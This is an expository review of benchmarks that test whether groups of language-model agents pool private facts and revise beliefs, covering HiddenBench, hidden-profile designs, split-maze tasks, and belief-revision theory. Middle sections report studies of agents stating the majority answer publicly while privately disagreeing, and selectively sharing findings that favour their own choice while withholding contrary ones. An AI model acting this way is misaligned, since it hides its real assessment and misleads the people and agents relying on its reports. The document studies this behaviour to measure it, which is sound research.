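# Collaborative problem-solving benchmarks for AI agents that must share beliefs and revise assumptions

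## What it means for agents to share beliefs and revise them

Collaborative problem-solving benchmarks are tests in which several AI agents work on one task and have to exchange messages to finish it. Each agent is a language model that receives instructions and the other agents' messages through a surrounding program. Test designers divide the facts among the agents, or start some of them with a wrong belief, and then check whether the group ends with the right answer. People build groups of models hoping the group will get further than any one member could, and these benchmarks test whether it does under controlled conditions.

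*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) opens with three agents diagnosing a system failure. One monitors network logs, another hardware sensors, and the third software exceptions, which are the errors a program raises when it cannot continue. To extend the example, suppose the failure has four equally likely causes: a broken network switch, a failing disk, a faulty update or a memory leak. The network agent sees normal traffic through the switch, the hardware agent sees that the disks pass their checks, and the software agent sees that the first errors came before the update. Each agent can rule out only one cause, so alone it has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. Two agents that share their findings can narrow the causes to two, and all three together can identify the memory leak. A more capable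 model in any one role would do no better alone, because it could not infer the missing facts from the ones it has.

The disk check in this story is private information, a fact that one agent has and the others lack. Partial observability is broader and means that an agent sees only part of the world it has to reason about. This can be true of an agent working alone or of a whole team reading the same incomplete log. Communication helps when agents see different parts, but it cannot supply information that every member lacks.

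If the three agents talk and then blame the disk, the failure has at least two explanations. They may not have exchanged their facts, or the puzzle may have been too hard for the model anyway. Experimenters separate these with a full-information control, in which they give a single agent every fact and ask for the answer. If it answers correctly, the facts suffice and the model can reason from them, so the task's difficulty does not explain the group's failure. In HiddenBench, Li and colleagues' benchmark, single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time, while groups with divided facts were right 30.1% of the time. The control does not rule out the opposite error, in which a group gets the right answer without exchanging anything because the facts all its agents already hold are enough to determine it. To check for this, experimenters also have to ask each agent for its answer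 before the discussion, when it should usually be wrong.

### Common ground

People can have the same information without it being common ground, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) shows. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know she is coming, but neither knows that the other does. If she had written to them jointly, her visit would have been common ground between them. The psychologist Herbert Clark defines common ground as the sum of what a set of people believe they share (Clark (2025), *Common Ground*, summarizes decades of work on it). In the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's later definition, a proposition is common ground when all participants accept it and take each other to accept it. Stalnaker (2002) traces the phrase to lectures by Paul Grice. Acceptance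 is weaker than belief, since people can accept a working hypothesis for the length of a conversation without believing it. This difference matters in practice for language models, because an agent may write "agreed" in the group's chat and give the experimenter another answer in private.

Taken literally, the definition never ends, because each party must also accept that the other accepts that they both accept it, and so on. Clark counts 30 propositions for two people up to the fourth level, and over 11,000 for a group of ten. The philosopher David Lewis avoided this regress with a shared basis, an event that shows each person both the fact and that the other has seen it too. For agents that communicate in text, a message in a channel they all read can serve as this basis, but a fact that the experimenter writes into every agent's private instructions cannot. In HiddenBench, agents do not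 learn whether their information differs from that of the others. An agent therefore cannot tell from its own instructions which of its facts the others lack, and at the start even the facts that everyone holds are not common ground.

An agent can post a fact without the others taking it in. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe how people establish that they have been understood. A speaker presents something, the partner gives evidence of having understood it, and the pair stop once the understanding is "sufficient for current purposes". The evidence may be a nod, a "yeah" or a next turn that fits. By that measure, an agent that strikes the disk off its list gives much better evidence of understanding than one that replies "good point".

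Clark doubts that artificial agents can share much common ground with people, because chatbots lack the personal histories and community memberships from which people draw it. A test among agents does not need all of this background, because its designers can look in the transcript for what one agent stated and the others accepted.

To know which fact to mention or what to ask, an agent needs some idea of what the others have not seen. Psychologists call this theory of mind, the ability to represent what another agent knows, believes or wants. Clark gives a demanding example from *Hamlet*, in which Gertrude knows that Polonius is behind the wall hanging and that Hamlet does not know this. The network agent only needs to infer that another agent probably has the disk readings and has not mentioned them. Li and colleagues attribute their groups' poor results to the lack of roughly this level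 of theory of mind.

Many of these tests use self-play, in which copies of one model take every role. This makes models easy to compare because each score reflects only one model. But the copies share any tendency the model has, such as agreeing too early, so a good score is weak evidence of how the model would work with a person or with another company's model.

### Two standards for changing a belief

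To judge whether an agent changed its mind well, a test needs a standard for what the change should have been. Bayesian updating supplies one in numbers. It treats a belief as a probability, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds. Odds of 1:3 on a memory leak mean one chance for it and three against, or 25%. Each report has a likelihood ratio: the probability of getting that report if there is a leak, divided by the probability of getting it if there is none. The rule is

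posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a monitoring tool reports a leak 60% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there is none, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 3. One report raises the odds of a leak from 1:3 to 3:3, a probability of 50%. A second report from an independent tool with the same likelihood ratio raises the odds to 9:3, a probability of 75%.

Now let the second report come from an agent that has only read the first and passes it on. It would have done so whether or not there was a leak, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the belief should stay at 50%. Stated exactly, the ratio for the second report takes the first as given:

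P(second report | leak, first report) ÷ P(second report | no leak, first report).

The same calculation works for partial copying. If the second agent copies half the time and otherwise checks with its own tool, the probabilities are 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Their ratio is 4/3, which raises the belief to only 57%, so an even chance of copying removes most of the second report's value.

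When agents in a group discussion all read each other's messages, it is hard to keep them from repeating one another. *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (Bezerra and Yamazaki, 2026) makes a similar point about robots and sensors, where two agreeing reports may not be independent confirmations. The benchmark provides a reference probability for every step of the evidence and discounts a source's stated confidence by its reliability, giving an effective accuracy of 0.5 + (confidence − 0.5) × reliability. A fully reliable source with 90% confidence has a likelihood ratio of 9. Halving its reliability lowers its accuracy to 70% and its likelihood ratio to about 2.3. Some scenarios contain evidence that should reverse the leading belief, while others contain weak counterevidence that should not, so an agent that always changes its mind fails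 the second kind.

The other standard does without numbers. The AGM account takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets it out in full. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, *K*, together with everything that follows from them logically. No real agent has worked out everything that follows from its beliefs; the philosopher Isaac Levi read the set as what the agent is committed to believing. Revision by a new sentence *p* has to put *p* into the set and keep the set consistent, and it should give up as little else as possible. The standard construction does this in two moves:

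*K* ∗ *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*.

First take out whatever implies that *p* is false, then add *p*.

Suppose the software agent believes that the update caused the failure, and that if it did, the first errors came after the update. Then the agent finds errors from the day before the update. These three claims cannot all be true. The agent could restore consistency by dropping either its belief about the update or the rule that causes come before effects, and logic alone does not determine which. To settle such cases, Gärdenfors added an ordering called epistemic entrenchment, under which beliefs that explain a great deal, such as general laws, should outlast single factual claims. The agent therefore drops its belief about the update, but keeps what it believed about the disks because the new finding has no bearing on it.

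The most controversial of the basic postulates for revision is "success", which requires that an agent's revised beliefs always include the new claim *p*. An agent may reasonably find a claim too implausible to accept. This issue comes up often in groups, because an agent receives *p* as a message from a teammate, who may be wrong. A test that expected every agent to adopt whatever it read would reward capitulation, which means changing an answer because others disagree, without any new evidence. The line between capitulation and justified revision is not perfectly sharp, because a bare vote from a teammate with private information carries some evidence, though less than the facts behind it would.

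Under AGM, revising by *p* changes nothing if *p* is already in the belief set, so a second independent report of *p* has no more effect than a repetition of the first. Bayesian updating can distinguish the two, but it needs likelihood ratios, which an experimenter can set in an artificial task but can seldom defend in a realistic one. Under either standard, a test cannot read a model's beliefs directly, so it scores the answer or probability that the model states.

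### From student elections to language models

Many of these tests are based on a design from social psychology called a hidden profile, in which the shared facts favour a wrong option and pooling the private facts reveals the right one. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked students in groups of four to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate's profile had 16 items, four of them negative. Candidate A's had eight positive items, while B's and C's had four each. In some groups, every member read the full profiles. In the others, each member read the same half of the items as everyone else, plus a quarter of the rest. In one version, every member saw only two of A's eight positive items but all four negative ones, and all four of B's positive items but only one negative one. Together, the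 members still had all the information.

Of the 18 groups with full profiles, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided profiles. In the version just described, discussion moved opinion in the wrong direction, as individual members' support for B rose from 61% to 75% and support for A fell from 25% to 20%. The seven groups with divided profiles that chose A all had at least two members who preferred A from the start. The experimenters had warned participants that their fellow members might have information they lacked.

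Stasser and Titus explained this as biased sampling. People argue for what they already prefer, and a fact that more people know has more chances to come up. If each of four members independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to one member comes up 30% of the time and a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) later found the same bias towards shared facts in groups of three choosing between two professors. They also found that only the amount of unshared information discussed affected the quality of the decision.

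In the 1985 experiment, Candidate A was "best" only in the sense that he had more of the qualities other students had rated as desirable. There was no objectively correct choice, and even with full profiles, only 67% of individuals preferred him before discussion. Benchmark designers mostly want tasks with a more clearly correct answer.

Research on human collaborative problem-solving has also examined how a group comes to accept a claim in conversation. In *Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue*, Khebour, Lai and colleagues (2024) studied groups of three doing the Weights Task, where people use a balance scale to work out the weights of coloured blocks. The researchers kept separate lists of open questions, claims with some evidence, and facts that everybody accepted. When one participant said that the red and blue blocks looked about equal and another answered "yeah, I suppose",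 the claim joined the accepted facts. When the first participant then said that both weighed 10 grams and the reply was "wait, let's see", that claim stayed on the list of claims with some evidence.

Research on language-model agents draws on both lines of work. HiddenBench, for example, includes tasks adapted from the hidden-profile experiments. The comparison with people is imperfect because a model usually has its facts in front of it throughout the discussion. Forgetting, which may explain part of what people leave out, should therefore matter much less.

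### Disclosing, integrating and revising

A group of agents can reach a wrong answer because its members fail to disclose, integrate or revise. Disclosing means telling the others what one knows, including by answering their questions. Integrating means combining the shared facts into a conclusion. Revising means giving up a conclusion when the facts count against it. An agent can be good at one of these and poor at another. For example, it may reason flawlessly from everything it has read but never mention a fact that only it has.

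Experimenters can isolate each ability by removing the need for the others. The full-information control tests integrating alone. Li and colleagues made every agent post all its facts in the first round, and their groups then solved nearly all the tasks, so those groups had been failing for lack of disclosure. To test revising, experimenters have to start an agent with a definite wrong belief, supply the evidence against it, and compare its answers before and after. Stasser and Titus's design mixed disclosing with revising, because their students wrote down a preference before they met. What the students remembered suggests that poor disclosure was at least part of the problem. After the discussion, members of the groups with divided profiles recalled more of the winner's good points, most of which they had read beforehand, but no more of the bad points that their teammates could have told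 them about.

### Three meanings of "alignment"

Papers in this field use "alignment" for three different things. In AI safety, it means that a system pursues the aims its developers and users intend. In dialogue research, it often means that participants' beliefs or use of words have come to match, which is more clearly called "agreement". Machine-learning papers also use it for a family of training methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. "Preference training" describes these methods without implying that they succeed. The word "alignment" is best kept for the safety sense. Agents can agree and still be wrong, however they were trained. For example, three agents might all blame the disk for a fault caused by a memory leak.

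## Group decisions that depend on unshared facts

Li and colleagues adapted the hidden profile to language models in HiddenBench, a set of 65 short stories that each end in a multiple-choice decision.

### The evacuation task

In one story, four agents must choose where to evacuate: West City, East Town or North Hill. All four read the same seven facts. A bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and North Hill has a driveway and walking trails. West City's hotels have supplies ready, and East Town offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill has a usable school that lacks privacy, and a mudslide blocks the walking trails. These facts make North Hill look like the worst choice.

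Each agent also has one fact of its own:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

Agents have to combine these facts in pairs. A high river alone leaves the bridge usable, and a release of water matters little if the river is low, but together they mean the bridge will soon flood. The truck and the fire together also rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by the driveway because the mudslide covers only the trails. An agent that hears one fact in a pair from a teammate may see no reason to change its mind until another teammate shares the other.

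Each agent votes and gives a reason before the discussion. The agents then take turns posting messages of one or two sentences, and vote again at the end. Li and colleagues normally report the share of individual votes that are correct. They also use a majority rule, which counts a group as correct if more than half of its members vote correctly. In the full-information control, each agent sees all eleven facts and votes without discussion.

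### Writing and filtering the tasks

Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks by hand, including the evacuation, and adapted five more from published experiments that had reliably misled human groups. They used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to write the other 57. They instructed it to invent a decision with at least three options, pick a wrong one as the decoy, and write shared facts that make the decoy look best. Each agent gets one private fact, which should not be enough to reveal the answer. GPT-4.1 also had to check that removing any one private fact would leave the answer uncertain.

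The researchers ran each of 200 candidate tasks ten times with GPT-4.1 agents that had all the facts, and ten times with agents that had only their own part. A task passed if, before any discussion, the agents with all the facts were right at least 80% of the time and the agents with divided facts at most 20%. Random guessing among three options would be right a third of the time, so in a three-option task the shared facts have to mislead the agents for their accuracy to be that low. Only 28.5% of the candidates passed.

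Because GPT-4.1 both wrote and screened the tasks, a task with a doubtful answer could pass if GPT-4.1 chose the listed answer when tested. Results from other models suggest that this caused few problems. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro chose the listed answer 98.1% of the time when it had all the facts, so few of the answers can be seriously in doubt. The decoys also work on models other than GPT-4.1, since none of the 15 models tested was right more than 21.7% of the time before discussion. The filter does not use discussion outcomes, so it did not directly select tasks on which GPT-4.1's groups fail. It also does not check that a group needs every private fact, so two or three may be enough in some tasks.

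### Results, and how much of the gap discussion closes

The 15 models come from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, and groups of each model held ten discussions per task. Discussion usually improved accuracy, with changes ranging from −0.4 percentage points for GPT-5-Nano to +45.4 for Gemini-2.5-Pro. Gemini-2.5-Pro groups reached the highest accuracy, 67.1%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash groups reached 55.0%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 percentage points lower in groups than with all the facts, and the GPT-5 models did little better in groups than the older and smaller GPT-4.1-Mini. A model's accuracy with all the facts was therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy in a group.

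Raw accuracy is hard to compare between groups that differ in how well they reason from complete information. A fairer measure is the share of the available improvement that discussion achieves:

share of gap closed = (accuracy after discussion − accuracy before) ÷ (full-information accuracy − accuracy before).

Li and colleagues compared people with GPT-4.1 on the three hand-written tasks. They recruited 96 participants, who chatted in 24 groups of four for up to 15 minutes. Each participant earned $1 for a correct final answer and another $1 if the whole group was right.

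| Group | Tasks | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 31% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65 | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% | 59% |
| Mistral-24B | 65 | 17.0% | 48.5% | 85.9% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 65 | 15.8% | 47.4% | 93.3% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65 | 18.5% | 39.5% | 88.1% | 30% |

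People reasoned less well than GPT-4.1 from complete information but gained much more from discussion. Gemini-2.5-Pro's 59% comes from all 65 tasks and the human figure from three, so the comparison does not show that the model outdoes people. Li and colleagues use a similar calculation, crediting a model with strong collective reasoning if it closes more than 40% of the gap and scores above 80% with all the facts. The human groups would fail the second condition.

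The models that Li and colleagues name date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. The last three rows of the table come from *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), which reports HiddenBench baselines for newer models as background to a program that steers the discussion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, closes less of the gap than the much smaller Mistral-24B. The two DeepSeek rows warrant some caution because the paper's appendix does not list either model among those tested. Some of the steered groups beat the agents that had all the facts, so the share of the gap closed can exceed 100%.

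In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the 65 tasks on a larger scale. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in August and September 2026 and found large gains from discussion. However, they changed the procedure in ways that make disclosure easier. Their agents know from the start that every participant holds a private fact, and each reply has a line for sharing one private fact with the group. Since a HiddenBench agent has only one private fact, it can disclose all its private information by filling in that line once. The gains may therefore come more from the new procedure than from the newer models.

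### What changes the result

To find out why groups fail, Li and colleagues varied one part of the procedure at a time, mostly using GPT-4.1 on the three hand-written tasks. With full information, GPT-4.1's accuracy on these tasks is 73.3%, below the 80% required for a generated task to enter the benchmark, so the hand-written tasks are harder to reason through than most of the set.

Accuracy rose with longer discussions up to 15 rounds, then fell. It was 10.8% after 5 rounds, 20.0% after 10, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. Li and colleagues suggest that discussions of 20 rounds entrench a wrong consensus. The evidence for that is weak, since the last two figures have uncertainties of 6.9 and 3.3 points. If those are standard errors, the 10-point fall is only about 1.3 times its standard error.

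A rough calculation shows how much longer discussions alone should help agents share facts. If each of the four agents in the evacuation task mentioned one of its eight facts at random each round, a given agent would have a 49% chance (1 − (7/8)⁵) of mentioning its private fact within 5 rounds, but the chance of all four doing so would be only 6%. Within 15 rounds, these chances would rise to 87% and 56%. If groups then reasoned as well as GPT-4.1 does with all the facts, they would be right about 41% of the time. Their actual accuracy of 23.3% suggests that the agents disclose less than they would by picking facts at random, or that they pay too little attention to what they hear.

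Prompts made a moderate difference. Asking the agents to be cooperative or to reason step by step left accuracy between 20% and 24%. Telling them that others might have different information raised it to 36.7%, and telling them to share all their information raised it to 46.7%. With a "very conflictual" prompt, 25.8% of individual votes were correct but no group had a correct majority, which a test that reported only individual votes would have missed.

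**Dissenting members** helped some models and hurt others, so tuning the number of dissenters on one model could easily make another worse. When one of four GPT-4.1 agents was told to take an adversarial stance, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but with two such agents it fell to 34.2%. GPT-5-Mini groups were never right without a dissenter and reached 36.1% accuracy with two or three. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, a single dissenter cut accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%.

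The largest effects came from experiments on 18 tasks, the three hand-written ones and 15 drawn at random:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% | 4.3% |
| Each agent posts all its facts in round one | 92.6% | 98.2% | – |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% | – |
| Exchange, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% | 74.3% |

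The exchange-then-decide protocol starts with two rounds in which each agent must share one or two facts relevant to the decision and give one reason why the current favourite may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

The baselines in this table are surprisingly low compared with the results on all 65 tasks. On the full set, ordinary discussion reached 55.0% with Gemini-2.5-Flash, 39.4% with Flash-Lite, and about 34% with GPT-4.1 (averaged over groups of three and four, weighted by the number of tasks). Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. A random draw of 15 tasks is unlikely to cause such a drop in all three models, so the baseline discussions probably followed a different procedure, perhaps with fewer rounds. Compared with the full-set figures, the protocol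 still more than doubles GPT-4.1's accuracy, but it improves Gemini-2.5-Flash by about 18 points instead of 55.

### Do agents fail to share facts or to use them?

Li and colleagues conclude that the failure "lies in surfacing information, not reasoning over it". Their best evidence is the forced-disclosure experiment, because limits of memory or logic cannot explain failures that disappear once all the facts are shared.

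However, forced disclosure changes both how many facts the group has and when it gets them. The group sees them all at the start, before anyone has argued for an option. In an ordinary discussion, a private fact may emerge in round eight, in a single sentence, after three teammates have settled on East Town. An agent could handle the first situation well and the second badly. An experimenter could test the second separately by posting the missing facts late in a discussion that has already gone wrong.

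The summarising agent also complicates the conclusion. It only repeats facts that others have disclosed, yet it raised Gemini-2.5-Flash from 17.3% to 71.3%, closing two thirds of the gap to the forced-disclosure result. Either those groups had been disclosing facts and then neglecting them, or the summaries helped agents notice missing facts and supply them. In both cases, the groups needed help keeping track of facts as well as volunteering them. GPT-4.1 gained much less from the same summaries, which fits the idea that its agents had disclosed fewer facts.

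A model that facilitates a group's discussion must have access only to what the group has disclosed, or it may give the answer away. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which 138 three-person human groups chose whom to hire. The facilitating model could not see the candidates' attributes, so it could influence how people discussed them but did not have access to the right choice.

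Mansuri and colleagues designed a hidden-profile task that measures how agents share information separately from how they use it. Five agents on a hiring panel choose between two candidates, and the better candidate has more positive findings. The shared briefing has three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most panellists privately hold one more for the weaker and two more for the stronger, so they each see the weaker candidate ahead by four to three. Pooling all the findings puts the stronger candidate ahead. In each of three rounds, an agent names its choice and may share one of its private findings with the panel.

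For each model, the researchers calculated a pooling rate, the share of rounds in which the disclosed evidence was enough to determine the answer, and a utilisation rate, the probability that the team was right when it was. Teams almost never succeeded without enough evidence, so

accuracy ≈ pooling rate × utilisation rate.

A team that pools enough evidence 80% of the time and uses it in half of those cases would be right about 40% of the time. So would a team that pools enough evidence 45% of the time and uses it in 90% of those cases. GPT-4o-mini, an older model that answers without a separate reasoning stage, resembled the first team, while the newer reasoning models resembled the second. GPT-4o-mini gained more from discussion, although it was the weaker model. The conclusion that agents reason well but fail to share information therefore fits the reasoning models better than it fits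 GPT-4o-mini.

The reasoning models also tended to post findings that supported their own choice and withhold those that pointed to the right answer. For example, a panellist who prefers the weaker candidate can post its one finding in that candidate's favour and withhold the other two. Mansuri and colleagues label the private findings as private and invite the agent to share one in every round, yet the bias remains. This is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' explanation that agents fail to recognise that others lack their information. The bias resembles the one that Stasser and Titus suspected in their students. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), a study of AI facilitation in human groups, lists it among the reasons people fail hidden profiles, along with limited time and effort.

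An agent can also keep back its disagreement. Mansuri and colleagues describe this with three rates. The withholding rate *c* is how often an agent states the majority's answer when its own previous private answer was different. The internalisation rate *a* is how often an agent that does so also gives the majority's answer in private. The net correction rate *γ* is the rate at which agents facing dissent move from wrong answers to right ones, minus the rate of moves in the other direction. If nearly everyone starts out wrong, the few agents with the right answer multiply in each round by

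1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

The correct minority grows only if this factor is above 1, so *c* must be below *γ* ÷ (*γ* + *a*). With *γ* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.3, the threshold is 0.4. If members withhold half of their disagreements (*c* = 0.5), the factor is 0.95 and the correct minority shrinks to nothing.

On HiddenBench, gains from discussion shrank as withholding rose above a group's threshold, as the formula predicts. The researchers tried to show that withholding caused this by having their program overwrite each agent's public answer with the majority's. The gain nearly vanished, but that was close to inevitable because they scored the final public answers, which the program had just overwritten. In a more informative experiment, the program published each agent's private answer instead, and only GPT-4o-mini's groups improved. The three newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8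 Flash, already gave the same answer in public and in private, so hidden disagreement cannot have limited them.

The formula also underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong initial majority. These recoveries happened when agents shared their private clues, which the formula does not account for. This supports Li and colleagues' main point that disclosure matters a great deal, but their explanation of why agents fail to disclose is less certain.

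The success of exchange-then-decide counts against that explanation too. In the evacuation task, the protocol limits each agent to sharing four of its eight facts. If agents chose at random, all four private facts would be shared in at most one discussion in 16. Success rates of 73% to 80% suggest that agents can pick out the facts that matter when the procedure requires it, even if nobody has told them that their teammates lack those facts. But the protocol suits the way GPT-4.1 wrote the tasks. GPT-4.1 was instructed to make the private facts disqualify the decoy, and the protocol has every agent look for a reason against the current favourite. The protocol might help less on tasks whose private facts support an option rather than count against one.

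### Group size

Li and colleagues report that failures get worse as groups grow. With GPT-4.1, discussion added 34.8 points in groups of three, 25.0 in groups of four, 6.4 in groups of five, 19.7 in groups of six and 0.6 in groups of seven. The decline was uneven, with groups of six gaining much more than groups of five. The original benchmark has 7 tasks for three agents and 58 for four, but the researchers generated only five new tasks for each larger size. One unusually easy or hard task can therefore move a result by up to 20 points, and repeating its discussions does not reduce this effect.

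Larger groups should also do worse because more agents have to disclose what they know. Each agent holds one private fact, and a well-made task requires all of them. If every agent has an 80% chance of disclosing its fact, a group of three will disclose all its facts 51% of the time, and a group of seven 21% of the time. The decline is therefore not evidence that agents are less likely to share facts in larger groups.

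To isolate the effect of group size, an experimenter has to keep the story and the number of facts the same. One way is to deal the clues of an existing task to any number of agents in turn. Small groups then have members with several clues, and large groups have members with none. This changes how much each agent has to contribute but not the problem itself.

### When to use a hidden-profile task

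HiddenBench does not tell agents that their information differs. Deployed agents more often have this information, because developers usually give each one a role, such as reading network logs or checking a contract, and can describe the other roles to it. The original procedure fits cases where the differences arise unnoticed, such as when two agents with the same instructions search the web and find different pages. For a team with assigned roles, a tester should describe those roles in the prompts, or run the tasks with and without the descriptions. GPT-4.1's score rose from 23.3% to 36.7% after a warning that information might differ, which gives a rough idea of how much such prompting can matter.

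These tasks are good for testing whether agents volunteer what only they know, and whether a new prompt, speaking order or message format makes them more likely to do so. They need no simulated world or human judge. They are also fairly cheap to run, since a four-agent discussion in Mansuri and colleagues' format takes about 28 model calls, or some 1,800 for all 65 tasks. The tester should record which private facts reach the transcript, because the final votes alone don't show whether a group never heard about the dam or heard and ignored it. Since the 65 tasks are public, newer models may have been trained on them. Li and colleagues' pipeline can produce new ones, preferably with a different model as the examiner.

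They are less suitable for testing whether agents revise their beliefs, because a group can fail without any member having read evidence against the group's first choice. Such a failure doesn't show how the members would have responded to that evidence.

Groups of four agents got 30.1% of the answers right and single agents got 80.7%, but each single agent had all the facts, while each group member started with only part of them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that one agent is better than four. The results do give developers a good reason to put all the information in one agent's hands when they can. When privacy, separate ownership or the volume of information prevents that, the relevant comparison is with a single agent that has only its own part of the facts. No model got more than 21.7% of the answers right under that condition.

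## Puzzles and plans with divided inputs and a checkable answer

Agents in HiddenBench have to discover that they hold facts their teammates lack. In the tasks in this section, agents usually know from the instructions that they each see only part of the input, and a program checks their joint answer against a known solution. They still have to describe what they see, combine it with what their teammates report, and work out a plan.

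### Two halves of a maze

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) give two agents partial copies of the same maze. Each copy hides a random half of the cells, but together the two copies show the whole maze. The maze is a six-by-six grid in which about 30% of the cells are walls, and the route takes seven to nine steps on average. The agents move one cell at a time, and a move counts as soon as both agree to it. Stepping into a wall ends the game. The agents have up to 50 turns and can write their messages in any format.

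This freedom complicates the grading. GPT-4.1 reads the transcript and extracts the agreed moves, and a program checks them against the real maze. The program tries many notations, such as row first or column first, and uses the most favourable reading. The main score gives partial credit:

weighted outcome = (*a* − *b*) ÷ *a*,

where *a* is the shortest distance from start to goal and *b* is the distance left from the last valid position. A pair that starts eight steps away and gets stuck two steps short scores 0.75. Partial credit can hide how rarely a pair finishes. Two copies of GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.39 but reached the goal in only 1% of games.

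For comparison, single agents attempted the mazes with either the full map or both half-maps, and could review their answer once. Half of the 32 models were nearly perfect with the full map, and about a third did clearly worse with two half-maps. Almost all of them did worse again when they worked with a copy of themselves. Performance seemed to drop most for small models trained to imitate larger ones. GPT-5 pairs finished 97% of the mazes, and GPT-5-nano pairs finished 5%.

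Some pairs failed because they never agreed on how to write a cell's coordinates. In a game between two copies of Grok-3, the first agent wrote positions as (row, column) and the second as (column, row). The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in both orders, so neither agent noticed the mismatch. The second agent reported a wall at (1,2), meaning the cell below the start. The first agent could see an open path at its own (1,2), to the right of the start, but gave up this correct belief because of its partner's report. It had also wrongly described the cell below the start as open, so the pair agreed to move down into the wall.

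The comparison with two half-maps is a good control because the single agent has the same information in the same form. But the single agent writes out its whole route at once and can correct it, while a pair has to get every step right as it goes. A pair that gets 95% of its moves right would finish an eight-step route 66% of the time (0.95⁸), even if its members understood each other perfectly. Having the single agent also play one move per turn would show how much of the gap comes from these errors.

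The grading program caused a few of the failures. GPT-5's failed games in the six-by-six maze came from notation that the program could not interpret. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up to explore separately, which the instructions did not clearly forbid but the program could not score, so their 23% success rate understates their performance. GPT-5 also did nearly as well in ten-by-ten mazes, so anyone testing current models will probably need larger mazes.

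### Strong and weak partners

A strong model usually lifts a weak one, but the pair rarely does as well as two copies of the strong model. These are the shares of mazes that pairs finished:

| Stronger model | Weaker model | Two copies of the stronger | Two copies of the weaker | Mixed, stronger starts | Mixed, weaker starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-nano | 97% | 5% | 65% | 51% |
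| Grok-3-mini | GPT-4.1 | 82% | 23% | 69% | 49% |
| o3 | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% | 1% | 52% | 31% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 64% | 4% | 53% | 39% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 74% | 4% | 34% | 36% |

Two copies of Gemini-2.5-Pro do better together than two copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash, but Pro is a worse partner than Flash for Flash-Lite. Davidson and colleagues noticed that Pro writes short messages, which another Pro can follow but a weaker model apparently cannot. A developer who used self-play scores to choose a partner for Flash-Lite would therefore choose the wrong model.

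The choice of score can also change which pairing looks better. GPT-4.1-mini and Flash-Lite have lower weighted outcomes together (0.28 to 0.32) than with copies of themselves (0.39 and 0.36), but they finish more mazes together (7% to 10%, against 1% and 4%).

In the first four rows, the share of mazes the pair finished was 14 to 21 percentage points higher when the stronger model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 tends to open with its entire half-map, an explicit coordinate system and a request for the missing cells. GPT-4.1-mini opens by proposing a move, such as going right. When o3 replies to such an opening, it partly adopts the same step-by-step style and no longer lays out the map.

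To test how much the opening matters, the researchers let o3 start a game and then replaced it with a copy of the weaker model. A single message from o3 substantially improved the result. When two weak models started the game, bringing in o3 helped less the longer they had been talking. Davidson and colleagues attribute the improvement to the coordinate system that o3's message establishes. But the message also includes half the map, and full disclosure at the start was enough to solve most HiddenBench tasks. Testing a message that explains the coordinates without listing the cells would separate the two effects.

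Common ground was also associated with higher scores across 53 model pairings (a correlation of 0.69). Two language models measured it by rating whether the agents had agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps and merged them. Games in which the agents planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, compared with 0.47 for the rest. Stronger models are more likely to do all of these things. The researchers adjusted for model strength but still warn against reading the results as causal.

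About half of the games contained a disagreement, and the odds of one were 40% lower between copies of the same model. Disagreement can help agents correct mistakes. In one game, Gemini-2.5-Flash claimed that a cell was a wall, and Grok-3-mini pointed out that the map Gemini had sent earlier showed a path there. Gemini checked its map and withdrew the claim, so its revision, unlike the one in the Grok-3 game, was based on evidence it could verify.

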